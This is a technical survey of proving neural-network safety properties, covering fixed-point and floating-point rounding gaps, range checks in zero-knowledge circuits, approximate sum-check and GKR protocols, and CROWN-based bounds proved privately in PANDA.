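Suppose a prover completes all this work and convinces the verifier that the sum is 0. The verifier has then learned something about a set of equations over $F_p$. To conclude that the network on a device is safe, it needs further arguments, because the same weights can define four different functions:

| Function | Arithmetic | Result for 0.2 × (−0.3) |
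|---|---|---|
| Real-valued network | exact | −0.06 |
| Floating-point network | 32-bit numbers with an exponent, rounded after each step | −0.0600000024 |
| Fixed-point network | multiples of 1/32, with products in multiples of 1/1024 | −0.0586 |
| Field equations | whole numbers modulo 9967 | 9907 |

Textbooks and most verification tools describe the real-valued network. Graphics processors usually run a floating-point version, and small devices often run a fixed-point version. The finite-field proof covers only the field equations, so extending its result to each of these versions needs a separate justification.

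### Fractions in a field

The last two rows come from an example in *Bionetta* (2025), a technical report by Rarimo and Distributed Lab on a system for proving single runs of a network. The system stores a fraction by multiplying it by a power of two and rounding to a whole number. With five binary places the factor is 32, so 0.2 becomes 6 (from 6.4) and −0.3 becomes −10 (from −9.6). A field has no negative numbers, so −10 becomes 9967 − 10 = 9957.

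The product 6 × 9957 is 59,742, which leaves a remainder of 9907 when divided by 9967. In this scheme, elements from 8192 upwards represent negative numbers, so we subtract 9967 and get −60. Each factor had five binary places, so the product has ten and represents −60/1024, or about −0.0586.

The field gives the right answer here because −60 lies in the range it can represent, which runs from −1775 to 8191. Outside that range, the two kinds of arithmetic give different results. The fourth power of −10 is 10,000, but in the field it is 33. With 20 binary places, we would read the fourth power of −0.3 as 0.00003 instead of 0.0095 (the exact value is 0.0081). This error, called wraparound, violates none of the field equations.

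A larger prime only postpones the problem, because every multiplication adds binary places. With 80 places per number, a fifth power has 400, which is too many even for the 254-bit prime that *Bionetta* uses. The system therefore drops surplus bits. Doing so inside a ReLU takes no extra work, because the system has to split the number into bits there anyway. An older system, keras2circom, doesn't drop bits, so its scaling factor has to shrink as the network gets deeper. At 30 layers the factor can be at most about 340, which leaves between two and three decimal digits of precision.

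### What range checks are for

Splitting a number into bits can let a dishonest prover misreport its sign. An element of $F_{9967}$ needs 14 bits, but 14 bits can represent every number up to 16,383. The element 6 has two 14-bit forms, 6 and 9973, because 9973 − 9967 = 6. The leading bit, which gives the sign, is 0 in the first form and 1 in the second.

A prover that uses the second form makes 6 look negative, and the ReLU equations then give 0 instead of 6. Each bit is still 0 or 1, and the bits still add up to the right field element, so the equations must also require that the number formed by the bits is less than 9967. Without such a check, a prover can get a false output accepted in a proof about one run, or hide a violation when it commits to the traces of all inputs in a region.

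Range checks like this one make up a large part of many proofs. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the equations that ezkl and zkml generate to prove single runs. Both systems translate each layer separately and add every check the layer could need on its own. Once the layers are connected, many checks repeat what other equations already guarantee. For example, if the next layer requires a value to lie between 0 and 100, an earlier check that it lies between 0 and 200 is unnecessary.

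Removing such checks takes care, because a check can be redundant only as long as another one remains. Suppose the equations require $x + y = 10$ and two range checks require $x$ and $y$ to lie between 0 and 10. Either check follows from the equation and the other check, so one can be removed. But if both are removed, a prover could choose $x = -5$ and $y = 15$.

Xue and colleagues' program records how it derived each bound, and removes a check only if a derivation remains that doesn't depend on any removed check. It also discards any bound whose derivation could involve wraparound. On seven types of network, it removed 3 to 25 percent of the equations from ezkl and 22 to 49 percent of those from zkml. Proving time fell by 73 percent for a small language model in ezkl, but by only 1 percent for one of the recurrent networks.

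The opposite fault, too few checks, is the dangerous one because a forged proof can then satisfy every equation. Xue and colleagues report that circomlib-ml, a public library of circuits for neural networks, lacked checks that soundness requires, and they had to add these before using it in their comparison. A verifier can't detect the fault from a proof, so someone has to examine the equations before the protocol starts.

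### Ranges that hold for every input

In a proof about one run, an out-of-range value does little harm. The honest prover can't satisfy the range check, so it produces no proof and nobody draws a false conclusion.

In a count of violations, an out-of-range value can hide a violation. If the range check is a factor of the polynomial $g$, the term is 0 for any input whose values leave the range, so that input is not counted even if the network's output on it is bad. We can prevent this by counting every such input as a violation, or by showing in advance that no input in the region can push a value out of range.

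Simple bounds that the verifier can calculate by itself are often enough for the second option. For example, suppose a unit adds 50 products of signed 8-bit numbers. Each product is at most 128 × 128 = 16,384 in size, so the sum is at most 819,200, which is below $2^{20}$. A 31-bit prime leaves room for sums more than a thousand times larger, so no input can cause wraparound there. If the unit then rounds and clamps its result to 8 bits, the same bound works for the next layer.

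The fixed-point network also needs an exact definition. Alsmann and colleagues define a fixed-point arithmetic by its set of numbers, a rounding rule and an overflow rule, and apply both rules after every operation. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 127 + 1 is 127 if the overflow rule clamps and −128 if it wraps around. The field equations have to follow the device's overflow rule unless the bounds show that no value overflows.

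The encoding with one variable per gate avoids wraparound. In each term of its sum, every variable is a single bit, so no stored value is larger than 1. If the device clamps 127 + 1 to 127, the circuit includes the gates that do this. Only the total count could wrap around, and the zero-check removes that risk. If the circuit is correct, the field equations then match the fixed-point network exactly, but each multiplication needs many gates.

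### From the fixed-point network to the real-valued one

A fixed-point network can be safe when the real-valued one isn't. Suppose a network computes only 0.2 × (−0.3), and any output of −0.06 or less is a violation. The real-valued result is −0.06, which is a violation, but fixed-point arithmetic gives −0.0586, which is safe.

A sufficiently large margin rules this out. Let $N(x)$ be the output of the real-valued network and $Q(x)$ that of the fixed-point network, and suppose that

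$$|N(x) - Q(x)| \le \eta \quad\text{for every input } x \text{ in the region.}$$

If $Q(x)$ is more than $\eta$ away from every bad output for every $x$ in the region, then the real-valued network is safe there too. Otherwise, $N(x)$ would be bad for some $x$ in the region, and $Q(x)$ would be within $\eta$ of that bad output, which contradicts the assumption.

In the example, the fixed-point result has a margin of about 0.0014. A theorem in *Bionetta* bounds the error of a single product by $2^{-\rho}\beta + 2^{-2\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the number of binary places and $\beta$ is twice the larger of the two factors in absolute value. Here the bound is about 0.02, far larger than the margin, so the rule doesn't apply.

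If the property is that the label doesn't change, the winning score may be up to $\eta$ too high and its rival up to $\eta$ too low, so the lead must exceed $2\eta$. The proof has to establish this for every input, which it can do by counting any input with a lead of $2\eta$ or less as a violation. To cover real inputs between the points of the fixed-point grid, the required lead must also allow for the grid spacing.

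### How the error grows with depth

The usefulness of the rule depends on $\eta$. Suppose that the fixed-point network has $f$ binary places, that it stores its inputs and weights exactly, and that each unit adds up its products exactly before it drops the surplus bits. Dropping them changes the result by less than $\delta = 2^{-f}$. Let $A$ be the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one unit. An error of at most $\eta_{\ell-1}$ in the values entering layer $\ell$ then becomes at most $A\eta_{\ell-1}$ in each total, and ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. So

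$$\eta_\ell \le A\,\eta_{\ell-1} + \delta, \qquad \eta_0 = 0.$$

For $A = 10$, the bound is $\delta$ after one layer, $11\delta$ after two and $111{,}111\,\delta$ after six. With 8 binary places, the six-layer bound is 434, which is too large to be useful for almost any property. With 24 places, it is about 0.007. Each further layer multiplies the bound by about ten, so keeping it constant takes about 3.3 more binary places per layer.

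Rounding the weights adds to this error. If a unit has 50 inputs of size at most 10, and each weight is off by up to $\delta/2$, its total can be off by another $250\delta$. Every layer then contributes $251\delta$ of new error instead of $\delta$, so keeping the same $\eta$ takes 8 more binary places. The calculation also assumes that no value reaches a clamp that the real-valued network lacks, so it needs bounds on the values that hold over the whole region.

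The verifier can compute $\eta$ this way by reading the weights once. This bound assumes that all the errors are in the same direction and that every layer enlarges them as much as it can, so the true difference is usually much smaller. But measurements on sample inputs can't replace the bound. Solberg's figure of 86.3 percent agreement between an integer language model and the original, for instance, doesn't give a value of $\eta$ that holds for all inputs.

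### Why the order of addition matters

Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant bits and rounds off the rest, so the order of additions can change the result. In double precision, which has 53 significant bits, $2^{53} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{53}$. Calculated from left to right, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ is 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ is 1.

Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units and combine the partial sums in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. The order can also vary between two runs on the same machine. Different orders can round differently, so the floating-point network is a family of functions, and a safety claim has to cover every order that can occur.

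Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested whether the guarantees of existing verification tools hold for the network that actually runs. They added a hidden backdoor to a digit classifier trained on MNIST, using extra units that respond to the number format or the order of additions. The network works normally in some environments, but in others the backdoor makes it misclassify nearly everything. One version, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 0.11 percent of the test images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11 percent in groups of ten.

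Szász and colleagues then gave four such networks to eight verification tools in ten configurations, including members of the CROWN family. All the tools detected the backdoor designed to be easiest to find. None reliably detected the backdoors that respond to the number format or to a rare order of additions. The rare order didn't occur in any of the eight environments they tried, so the fault it would trigger is possible but hasn't been observed. They argue that a tool should detect this backdoor anyway, because nobody can list all the orders that a complex system might use.

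The tools failed even though their designers had accounted for rounding. A tool that tracks intervals, for example, rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its interval always contains the exact real result. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval can still miss the floating-point result if the device adds in a different order from the tool. The interval is reliable if the device always uses one known order and the tool follows the same order, precision and rounding rules.

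More precise arithmetic in the tool doesn't help, because the tool would still be analysing a different function from the network that runs. Likewise, even an exact finite-field proof doesn't show what a backdoor does when the order of additions changes if the proof covers only the real-valued network.

### Adding a bound for floating-point errors

Some tools deliberately overestimate how sensitive a network is, which might compensate for rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof. The certifier declares an image's winning label safe if its lead over each other label exceeds $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of that lead and $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted change to the image.

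Murray found false certificates, where a 32-bit network labels two images differently although the certifier had ruled this out, but only for values of $\varepsilon$ around a millionth. At the values researchers normally use, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search found none for three normally trained networks.

The results were different when the attacker could choose the weights. Murray added large constants to the networks that cancel in exact arithmetic but increase rounding errors about a millionfold. Accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found a permitted change that altered the label. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it refuted 370 certificates, 7.9 percent of those issued.

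To repair the certifier, Murray bounds the gap between the real-valued and floating-point networks layer by layer:

$$D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell.$$

As in the fixed-point case, $\alpha_\ell$ limits how much a layer can enlarge the error it receives, and $\beta_\ell$ limits the rounding error the layer adds. But floating-point rounding error is proportional to the magnitude of the numbers involved, so $\beta_\ell$ grows with the size of the values in the layer. The bound therefore accounts for the large constants even though they cancel.

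The new test requires the lead to exceed $L\varepsilon$ plus two error terms. The first covers the difference between the device's floating-point lead and the real-arithmetic lead on the original image. The second covers the same difference on every changed image, where the proof converts the real-arithmetic lead back to floating point. These conversions are necessary because a floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant, since rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

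The stricter test rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found, and it takes a few milliseconds per input. It also rejects some inputs that the original test accepted. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each version certifies for 32-bit networks:

| Data | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Bounded with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
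| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

For the last column, the certifier also runs the network on the given image in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the actual size of the values and errors. CIFAR-10 does worst mainly because its inputs are large compared with the permitted change. A network of the same shape lost only 1.16 percentage points on another version of the EMNIST data. In 16-bit arithmetic, the bounds are too loose to certify anything.

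This method largely solves the problem of changes in the order of addition, because its error bound for a sum of products holds for any order, although the machine-checked version fixes one. Overflow would invalidate the bound, so the certifier also checks, layer by layer, that no permitted change to the input can cause overflow. The method still assumes a known number format and standard rounding, and it covers only networks without smooth activation functions.

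The same kind of bound could extend a finite-field proof to a floating-point network. The recursion needs only a limit on the size of the inputs, so it can cover a whole region as well as the surroundings of one image. If the fixed-point network differs from the real-valued one by at most $\eta_1$, and the real-valued one differs from the floating-point one by at most $\eta_2$, then proving a margin of more than $\eta_1 + \eta_2$ for the fixed-point network is enough to show that the floating-point network is safe. For a network with a backdoor like those above, $\eta_2$ would be enormous, so the proof would correctly fail.

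### Checking each run within a tolerance

Another approach is to check each run after it happens. *TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2026) argues that small rounding differences rarely affect what a user sees, so a check should accept any result within a suitable tolerance. In this system, a company runs a network and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the result. Anyone with similar hardware can repeat the run and object. The two sides then split the computation into smaller and smaller parts until they find a single operation, such as one matrix product, on which they disagree.

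To settle the dispute, the system either compares the disputed result with a worst-case rounding bound or has a committee repeat the operation and vote, using tolerances measured beforehand on different graphics processors. For language models, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds. Yao and colleagues' attacks on their own system never succeeded against the measured tolerances, but up to 2.4 percent of those on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded against the worst-case bounds. The system slowed normal runs of that model by about 0.3 percent.

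This supports a claim about one run, not about every input in a region. It could complement a universal proof, which would show that the real-valued network is safe by some margin, while the tolerance check would show that a given run stayed close to that network. But the tolerances apply to single operations, and Yao and colleagues deliberately avoid adding up worst-case errors across the whole network because the total would be too loose. Without such a total, nobody can compare the tolerances with the margin. The measured tolerances are also based on samples, and the committee needs an honest majority.

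### Running the network in whole numbers

We can avoid most of these difficulties by running the same integer network that the proof describes. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows, so $\eta$ is 0 and the property needs no margin.

However, it matters where the device clamps its values. In signed 8-bit arithmetic with clamping after every addition, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 127 − 100 = 27, while 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100. The units of Henzinger and colleagues avoid this dependence on order because they use a wide register for the total and clamp only at the end. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising route because its rounding error has a fixed limit, which also makes it convenient here.

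The owner has to deploy the integer network, which may be less accurate than the original. But making floating-point software produce identical bits on every machine is harder than using integers. Yao and colleagues object that it would mean giving up the manufacturers' optimized libraries, redesigning parallel sums by hand and restricting the choice of hardware. Integer arithmetic removes the need to fix the order of sums, but every device must still follow the same rules for rounding and for functions such as softmax.

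### Which network should the proof be about?

Szász and colleagues want verification to target the deployed network, because it is the one that acts and an attacker who knows the deployment environment can make it behave quite differently from the ideal one. Alsmann and colleagues also consider finite-width arithmetic the more relevant setting in practice. They ask whether a trained network is safe after conversion to fewer bits, regardless of how closely it resembles the original.

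The case for analysing the ideal network is that one analysis can serve many devices, whereas a proof about a particular deployment may no longer apply after a change of library, graphics processor or group size. Szász and colleagues expect reliable verification of deployed networks to require an impractical amount of computation without strong assumptions about the environment, and they don't propose a method. Murray keeps the real-valued network as the basis of the analysis and adjusts only the error terms to the number format. The failure to find false certificates at ordinary values of $\varepsilon$ also suggests that rounding is a minor problem for normally trained networks. That is reassuring if the weights come from a trusted source, but an untrusted supplier can choose weights that make rounding a major problem.

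Sum-check could in principle be applied directly to the deployed floating-point network. Floating-point addition can be written as a circuit, and the order of additions could become part of the input, so that the sum covers every combination of an input and an order. The sum would be 0 exactly when no combination leads to a violation. But there are about $3 \times 10^{76}$ ways to add 50 numbers two at a time. For each unit that adds 50 numbers, the verifier would need roughly 254 extra input bits, which is manageable, but a prover that goes through all the terms would have about $10^{76}$ times as much work for just one such unit.

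An integer network is the most practical target for a proof by counting, and if the same integer network runs on the device, the proof applies to it directly. If the device has to use floating-point numbers, it is more realistic to prove safety for the integer or real-valued network and bound the rounding errors than to count over all orders of operations. However, this proof fails for any network whose safety margin is smaller than the bound, even if the network is safe.

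## Can the proof be carried out with approximate real arithmetic?

In a finite field, two different numbers are never close, so a finite-field proof needs separate arguments about rounding before it applies to a real-valued or floating-point network. The prover and verifier could instead compute with rounded numbers, with the verifier accepting small discrepancies. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025; EUROCRYPT 2026) presents such a protocol for proving that a sum is close to a claimed value. The two parties may use any number format and add in any order, as long as each operation is accurate enough.

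### Sum-check with a tolerance

The rounds are the same as in the classical protocol except for the checks. In round 1, the verifier accepts if the two half-sums add up to the claimed value to within a tolerance $\delta$. The tolerance halves in every round, so with $v$ variables it is $\delta/2^v$ when the verifier finally evaluates the polynomial itself.

The tolerance has to shrink because a prover can halve an error by splitting it evenly between the two half-sums. Repeated halving would eventually bring any error below a constant tolerance. But an honest prover's rounding errors must fit within the smallest tolerance. If each arithmetic operation is off by at most $\varepsilon$ and the polynomial has individual degree $d$, this requires $\delta$ to be at least about $d \cdot 2^v \cdot \varepsilon$.

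Soundness now applies only to claims that are wrong by more than some larger amount $\Delta$. The protocol promises nothing about smaller errors.

### Why counting roots is not enough

Classical soundness depends only on the probability that a random challenge hits a root. When the verifier tolerates small differences, it can also miss an error if the challenge lands where the polynomial is small but not zero. For example, $X^3$ has only one root, but it stays below 0.001 on a tenth of the interval from 0 to 1.

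Bitan and colleagues therefore use an inequality that Evgeny Remez proved in 1936. If a polynomial of degree $d$ has absolute value at most $c$ on a fraction $m$ of an interval, then on the whole interval its absolute value is at most

$$\Big(\frac{4}{m}\Big)^d c.$$

For degree 3 and $m = 1/10$, the factor is $40^3 = 64{,}000$. A cubic polynomial that reaches 1 somewhere in the interval can therefore stay below 1/64,000 on at most a tenth of it.

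The verifier draws its challenges from a finite set $S$ of evenly spaced points, which adds at most $d/|S|$ to the probability of an unlucky challenge. The protocol also works over the complex numbers, with roots of unity (solutions of $z^N = 1$ for some $N$) as challenges. These lie on the unit circle, where a sharper inequality from 2020 gives better bounds.

### An error that shrinks in every round

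With real numbers, a cheating prover can shrink its error gradually over the rounds instead of relying on a single lucky challenge. For the earlier unsafe network with $g = x_1x_2$, the true sum is 1. A prover that claims 0 can send the zero polynomial in both rounds and pass both checks on the half-sums exactly. If the challenges are 0.5 and 0.7, the prover's claim stays at 0 while the true value falls to 0.5 after the first round and 0.35 after the second. The verifier computes $g(0.5, 0.7) = 0.35$ and rejects only if its tolerance is smaller than that.

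With 40 input bits and a violation only where all of them are 1, $g$ is the product of the 40 variables. When each variable is chosen at random between 0 and 1, the value of $g$ is typically around $10^{-17}$. The error has almost disappeared, even though no challenge was a root.

To bound the probability of such attacks, Bitan and colleagues track the total shrinkage over all the rounds. They obtain

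$$\text{soundness error} \le \frac{vd}{|S|} + 2^v\Big(\frac{(v+1)\,\delta}{\Delta}\Big)^{1/c_d},$$

where $c_d$ is about $3d$ for real challenges and $2d$ for complex ones. The first term comes from the classical protocol. The second bounds the probability that the error shrinks from $\Delta$ to the tolerance. To push the second term below $2^{-\lambda}$, the ratio $\Delta/\delta$ has to be about $2^{c_d(v+\lambda)}$, so every variable costs roughly $c_d$ bits of precision.

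Bounding each round separately would be simpler, but it would allow for the worst plausible shrinkage in every round at once, so the required number of bits would grow like $vd\log v$ instead of $vd$. The more careful proof is easier to get wrong, and Bitan and colleagues thank a reader for finding a small error in the soundness proof of an earlier manuscript.

The gap required between $\delta$ and $\Delta$ is reasonable for moderate numbers of variables. The paper's main example is a proof that two lists of about a billion numbers have an inner product close to 0, which takes 30 variables of degree 2. By the paper's calculation, a gap of 111 bits gives a soundness error of 1/2. With 227 bits and enough possible challenges, the error falls below one in a billion.

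Gradual shrinking becomes a much stronger attack if no live verifier sends the challenges. A common way to turn an interactive proof into a text that anyone can check is to compute each challenge by hashing the prover's earlier messages. The prover can then try many versions of a message until it gets a favourable challenge. Suppose a complex version with 20 rounds has a soundness error of $2^{-40}$ against a live verifier. The prover's chance of making enough progress in a single round is then about $2^{-4}$, so it needs around 16 attempts per round, or a few hundred in total instead of a trillion. Bitan and colleagues describe a cheating strategy that comes close to this estimate.

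### What a count of zero would take

Bitan and colleagues don't apply their protocol to counting, but their bound implies that the verifier could tell 0 violations from 1 if $\Delta$ is below 1, say 1/2, because the number of violations is an integer. Wraparound can't occur, because a positive count is always at least 1.

The zero-check was the better choice in a finite field, but it is a poor choice for approximate real arithmetic. With real challenges between 0 and 1, the random weight of a single violation among 40-bit inputs is typically around $10^{-17}$. Polynomials in many variables have this problem in general, because they can be tiny at most points and large elsewhere. Bitan and colleagues conclude that the Schwartz–Zippel lemma has no useful approximate version for several variables.

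The plain count also requires very large messages. For the ACAS Xu network with 8-bit numbers, the encoding with one variable per gate has up to 18 million variables of degree at most 3. Over the complex numbers, $c_3$ is about 6.3, so the ratio $\Delta/\delta$ accounts for 114 million bits. The shrinking tolerance adds one bit per variable. Each real or imaginary part therefore needs about 132 million bits after the binary point, or 16 megabytes. The messages would total more than 2,000 terabytes, compared with 1.2 gigabytes over a finite field.

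These numbers are polynomial in the size of the circuit, so the protocol is efficient by the standards of complexity theory. A tighter analysis might reduce the roughly 7 bits per variable, but it can't remove the growth, because for a product of $n$ variables, sending zero polynomials shrinks the error by about 1.4 bits per round.

Computing exactly with real numbers would make the tolerance unnecessary, and the soundness error would return to $vd/|S|$. But the numbers get longer with every challenge. According to Bitan and colleagues, the exact approach needs a number of bits proportional to $vd\lambda$, which for the ACAS Xu circuit and $\lambda = 40$ is about 2 billion.

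Complexity theorists also study an idealized machine that stores any real number exactly in one memory cell and adds or multiplies two such numbers in one step, so the length of the numbers doesn't matter. Sergei Ivanov and Michel de Rougemont, and later Martijn Baartse and Klaus Meer, studied interactive proofs for such machines. Classical sum-check works unchanged on them. No physical computer can store numbers this way, so a real implementation would have to handle either the 2 billion bits or the rounding errors.

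### Approximate GKR

An approximate version of GKR would need far fewer rounds than the sum over gate variables. Bitan and colleagues left this version for future work, and Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, a preprint. They say they used language models to discuss and check the theorems.

One obstacle was the step that merges two claims about a layer into one, at a random point on the line through their two points. Over the complex numbers, that point generally isn't on the unit circle, where the error bounds hold. Das and colleagues keep both points and combine the claimed values. If the prover claims the values $a$ and $b$, the verifier picks a random root of unity $\lambda$ and continues with the single claimed value $a + \lambda b$. The gate names must also be written with numbers on the circle, in the simplest case 1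 and −1 instead of the bits 0 and 1.

If the two claims are wrong by $e_a$ and $e_b$, the merged claim is wrong by $e_a + \lambda e_b$. The errors can cancel for one particular $\lambda$, but the prover must commit to $a$ and $b$ before it learns $\lambda$. The chance that the merged error is less than a hundredth of the larger of $e_a$ and $e_b$ in size is at most about one in a hundred.

The other difficulty is that an error may shrink below the tolerance as it passes through hundreds of layers. Das and colleagues set the thresholds by working backwards from the input layer, where the verifier compares the last claim with values it knows. They calculate how large an error must be one step earlier in the proof to remain detectable with high probability, and repeat this until they reach the output. They then set the basic tolerance small enough that the threshold at the output is at most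 $\Delta$. The number of bits needed grows linearly with the depth of the circuit, up to logarithmic factors.

One of their applications shows that approximate arithmetic is enough, in principle, for quantized networks. They build a circuit for any computation that uses a limited amount of memory. All its gate values are −1, 0 or 1, so $\Delta = 1/4$ is enough to distinguish yes from no, and the numbers need only polynomially many bits. Approximate interactive proofs therefore exist for every problem in PSPACE, including the safety of a network on a finite grid.

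The circuit with one copy per input is more direct, and the paper's formulas give an estimate of how many bits each number needs. For ACAS Xu at 8 bits per input, one copy is about 500 logic gates deep. The protocol accepts only addition and multiplication gates, and a NAND gate takes at least two layers of these, so the circuit has about 1,000 layers plus 40 for adding up the violations. The paper's bound then allows up to 200,000 sum-check rounds. At a soundness error of 1/2, each round adds about 45 bits to each number, for a total of about 9 million bits per number.

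This is about a fifteenth of the precision that the sum over gate variables needs, and the messages shrink to between one and two terabytes. The finite-field version needs 3 megabytes. For the digit classifier, by the same formulas, approximate GKR would need more precision than the sum over gate variables, with billions of bits per number compared with about 350 million. This is because the classifier has 4,704 input bits, so adding up the violations takes 4,704 layers, and every gate name has to include the number of its copy.

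Das and colleagues show that the prover can compute its messages with about $S \log S$ operations for a circuit of size $S$, but here $S$ includes a factor of $2^n$.

### ReLU with additions and multiplications

These estimates use circuits that work on single bits, and for those circuits finite-field arithmetic is exact and takes much less computation. Real arithmetic seems better suited to circuits that represent each value as a single number instead of a string of bits, but ReLU then needs a polynomial approximation again. A high degree is also a bigger problem in real arithmetic than in a finite field, because the number of bits per variable grows in proportion to the degree.

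With approximate GKR, we can avoid writing down a polynomial of high degree by applying one of low degree many times. Neither paper does this, but the polynomial

$$s(t) = 3t^2 - 2t^3$$

is suitable. It leaves 0, 1/2 and 1 where they are and moves every other number between 0 and 1 away from 1/2, towards 0 or 1. Starting from 0.49, for example, ten applications give about 0.075, and fifteen give about $3 \times 10^{-22}$.

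Let $x$ be a unit's total, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Applying $s$ repeatedly to $(1+x)/2$ and multiplying the result by $x$ approximates ReLU. Twelve applications bring the approximation within about 0.001 of the true value everywhere in the range. Staying within half a unit across a 22-bit register takes 33 applications and roughly 130 gates, whereas a single polynomial would need degree about 590,000. As with any polynomial approximation, the scaling must keep $x$ between −1 and 1 over the whole region.

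The division in softmax needs only additions and multiplications too. To divide by $b$, we can start with a rough guess $y$ for $1/b$ and repeatedly replace it with $y(2 - by)$. If the first guess is close enough, each replacement roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

### The jump at the boundary

The violation indicator is harder to approximate because it jumps from 0 to 1. Suppose the network's output is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and an output of 1/2 or more is a violation. Applying $s$ fifteen times turns every output of at most 0.49 into a number below $10^{-21}$. Even if all $2^{40}$ inputs produce such outputs, the total stays below $10^{-8}$. An output of at least 0.51 adds almost exactly 1 to the total.

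An output of exactly 1/2 contributes 1/2 no matter how many times we apply $s$. No term is negative, so a total below 1/2 proves that every output on the grid is acceptable. But a safe network can fail this test. For example, two inputs with outputs of 0.4999 contribute about 0.46 each, so the total exceeds 1/2 even though neither is a violation.

Applying $s$ more times would fix this example but not the underlying problem. A continuous function that is close to 0 for acceptable outputs and close to 1 for bad ones must pass through 1/2 somewhere in between. With many inputs, each acceptable output must contribute far less than 1/2. An honest prover can therefore be sure of passing only if the network is safe by some margin.

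The margin must also cover the errors of the approximate ReLU units. The protocol establishes the result of exact arithmetic to within $\Delta$, so a claim about a floating-point device also needs a bound on the device's rounding errors. Bitan and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are hard to obtain for machine learning.

Even with a sufficient margin, switching to approximate real arithmetic would increase the prover's work for ACAS Xu. It would reduce the 6 million gates per input to about 70,000 additions and multiplications. But the ReLU approximations add around 600 layers, and by the formulas of Das and colleagues, the numbers would then need to be about 5 million bits long instead of 128. For each of the $2^{40}$ inputs, the prover would have to process several hundred times as many bits as in the finite-field version.

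## How do existing proofs about every input in a region avoid counting?

Counting violations takes a lot of computation because the prover usually has to go through every input or every activation pattern. But the prover doesn't need a count if a simpler fact rules out violations. For example, if outputs of 3 or more are violations, proving that the output never exceeds 2 is enough. Existing systems prove whole regions safe this way. Some calculate one bound for the region, and others divide it into cases and rule out violations in each.

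### Bounding the output with straight lines

The verification tools of the CROWN family build on an algorithm of that name from 2018. CROWN encloses each activation function between two straight lines, so the network's output lies between two linear functions of the inputs. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, set out the procedure, which comes down to five steps:

1. Calculate the interval of possible totals for each unit in the first layer.
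2. For each unit, choose a line above the activation function and a line below it. They only need to enclose the function on that unit's interval.
3. Write each total in the next layer as a weighted sum of the previous units' outputs, and replace each output by one of its lines. An upper bound takes the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. Continue backwards through the layers until only the inputs are left.
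4. Find the largest and smallest values of the resulting linear functions over the region. If every input has its own range, this means setting each input to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the output layer.

For example, suppose a ReLU unit's total $z$ lies between −2 and 2. The upper line joins the values of ReLU at the two ends, which are 0 and 2, so it is $z/2 + 1$. The lower line passes through the origin with slope 1 or 0. CROWN uses slope 1 if the interval extends at least as far above 0 as below it, as it does here, so the lower line is $z$. If an interval doesn't cross 0, ReLU is a straight line there, so both lines match it exactly.

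The toy network that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ has two such units if both inputs are real numbers from 0 to 2. With $z = x_1 - x_2$, their totals are $z$ and $-z$, so

$$\text{output} \le \Big(\frac z2 + 1\Big) + \Big(-\frac z2 + 1\Big) = 2.$$

The property requires an output below 3, so this proves it for every real input in the region. Adding the units' intervals would not have proved it, because each unit alone can reach 2, which gives a bound of 4. Backward substitution gives a tighter bound because the dependence on $z$ cancels.

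### Proving the bounds in a finite field

PANDA, which Zhong and colleagues presented in August 2026, proves a CROWN result without revealing the weights. A hospital could use it to show that its model is robust without publishing weights that might leak patient data.

The prover first runs CROWN outside the proof, in rounded arithmetic. It then commits to the weights and all intermediate values, and proves over a finite field that they satisfy CROWN's equations. The proof uses sum-check for the matrix products and a lookup argument for sign tests and ranges. Because CROWN is a verification tool, the claim covers every input in the region.

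The proof must also show that each pair of lines is valid. For ReLU, it is enough that the upper line meets the function at both ends of the interval and that the lower line passes through 0 with slope 0 or 1. For sigmoid and tanh, CROWN finds its lines by an iterative search. PANDA doesn't repeat the search inside the proof, because checking four points is enough to confirm the result. A line's height above a smooth curve is smallest either at an end of the interval or where the line and the curve have the same slope. The sigmoid is steepest at 0 and flattens out on both sides, so it has the same slope as the line at no more than two points, which are checked along with the two ends.

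On the interval from −2 to 0.5, for example, CROWN's upper line for the sigmoid joins the two ends of the curve and has slope 0.201. The sigmoid has this slope at −0.948 and 0.948. At −0.948 the line is at 0.331, above the curve's 0.279, as required. At 0.948 the line is at 0.713, below the curve's 0.721, but this point is outside the interval, so it doesn't matter.

Revealing which points lie outside the interval would reveal something about the weights. PANDA therefore uses a single condition for the right-hand point $z_2$:

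$$(u - z_2)\,\big(h(z_2) - \sigma(z_2)\big) \ge 0,$$

where $u$ is the upper end of the interval and $h$ is the line. If $z_2$ is below $u$, the line must not be below the curve there. In the example both factors are negative, so the product is positive and the line passes. Zhong and colleagues prove that CROWN's own lines always pass.

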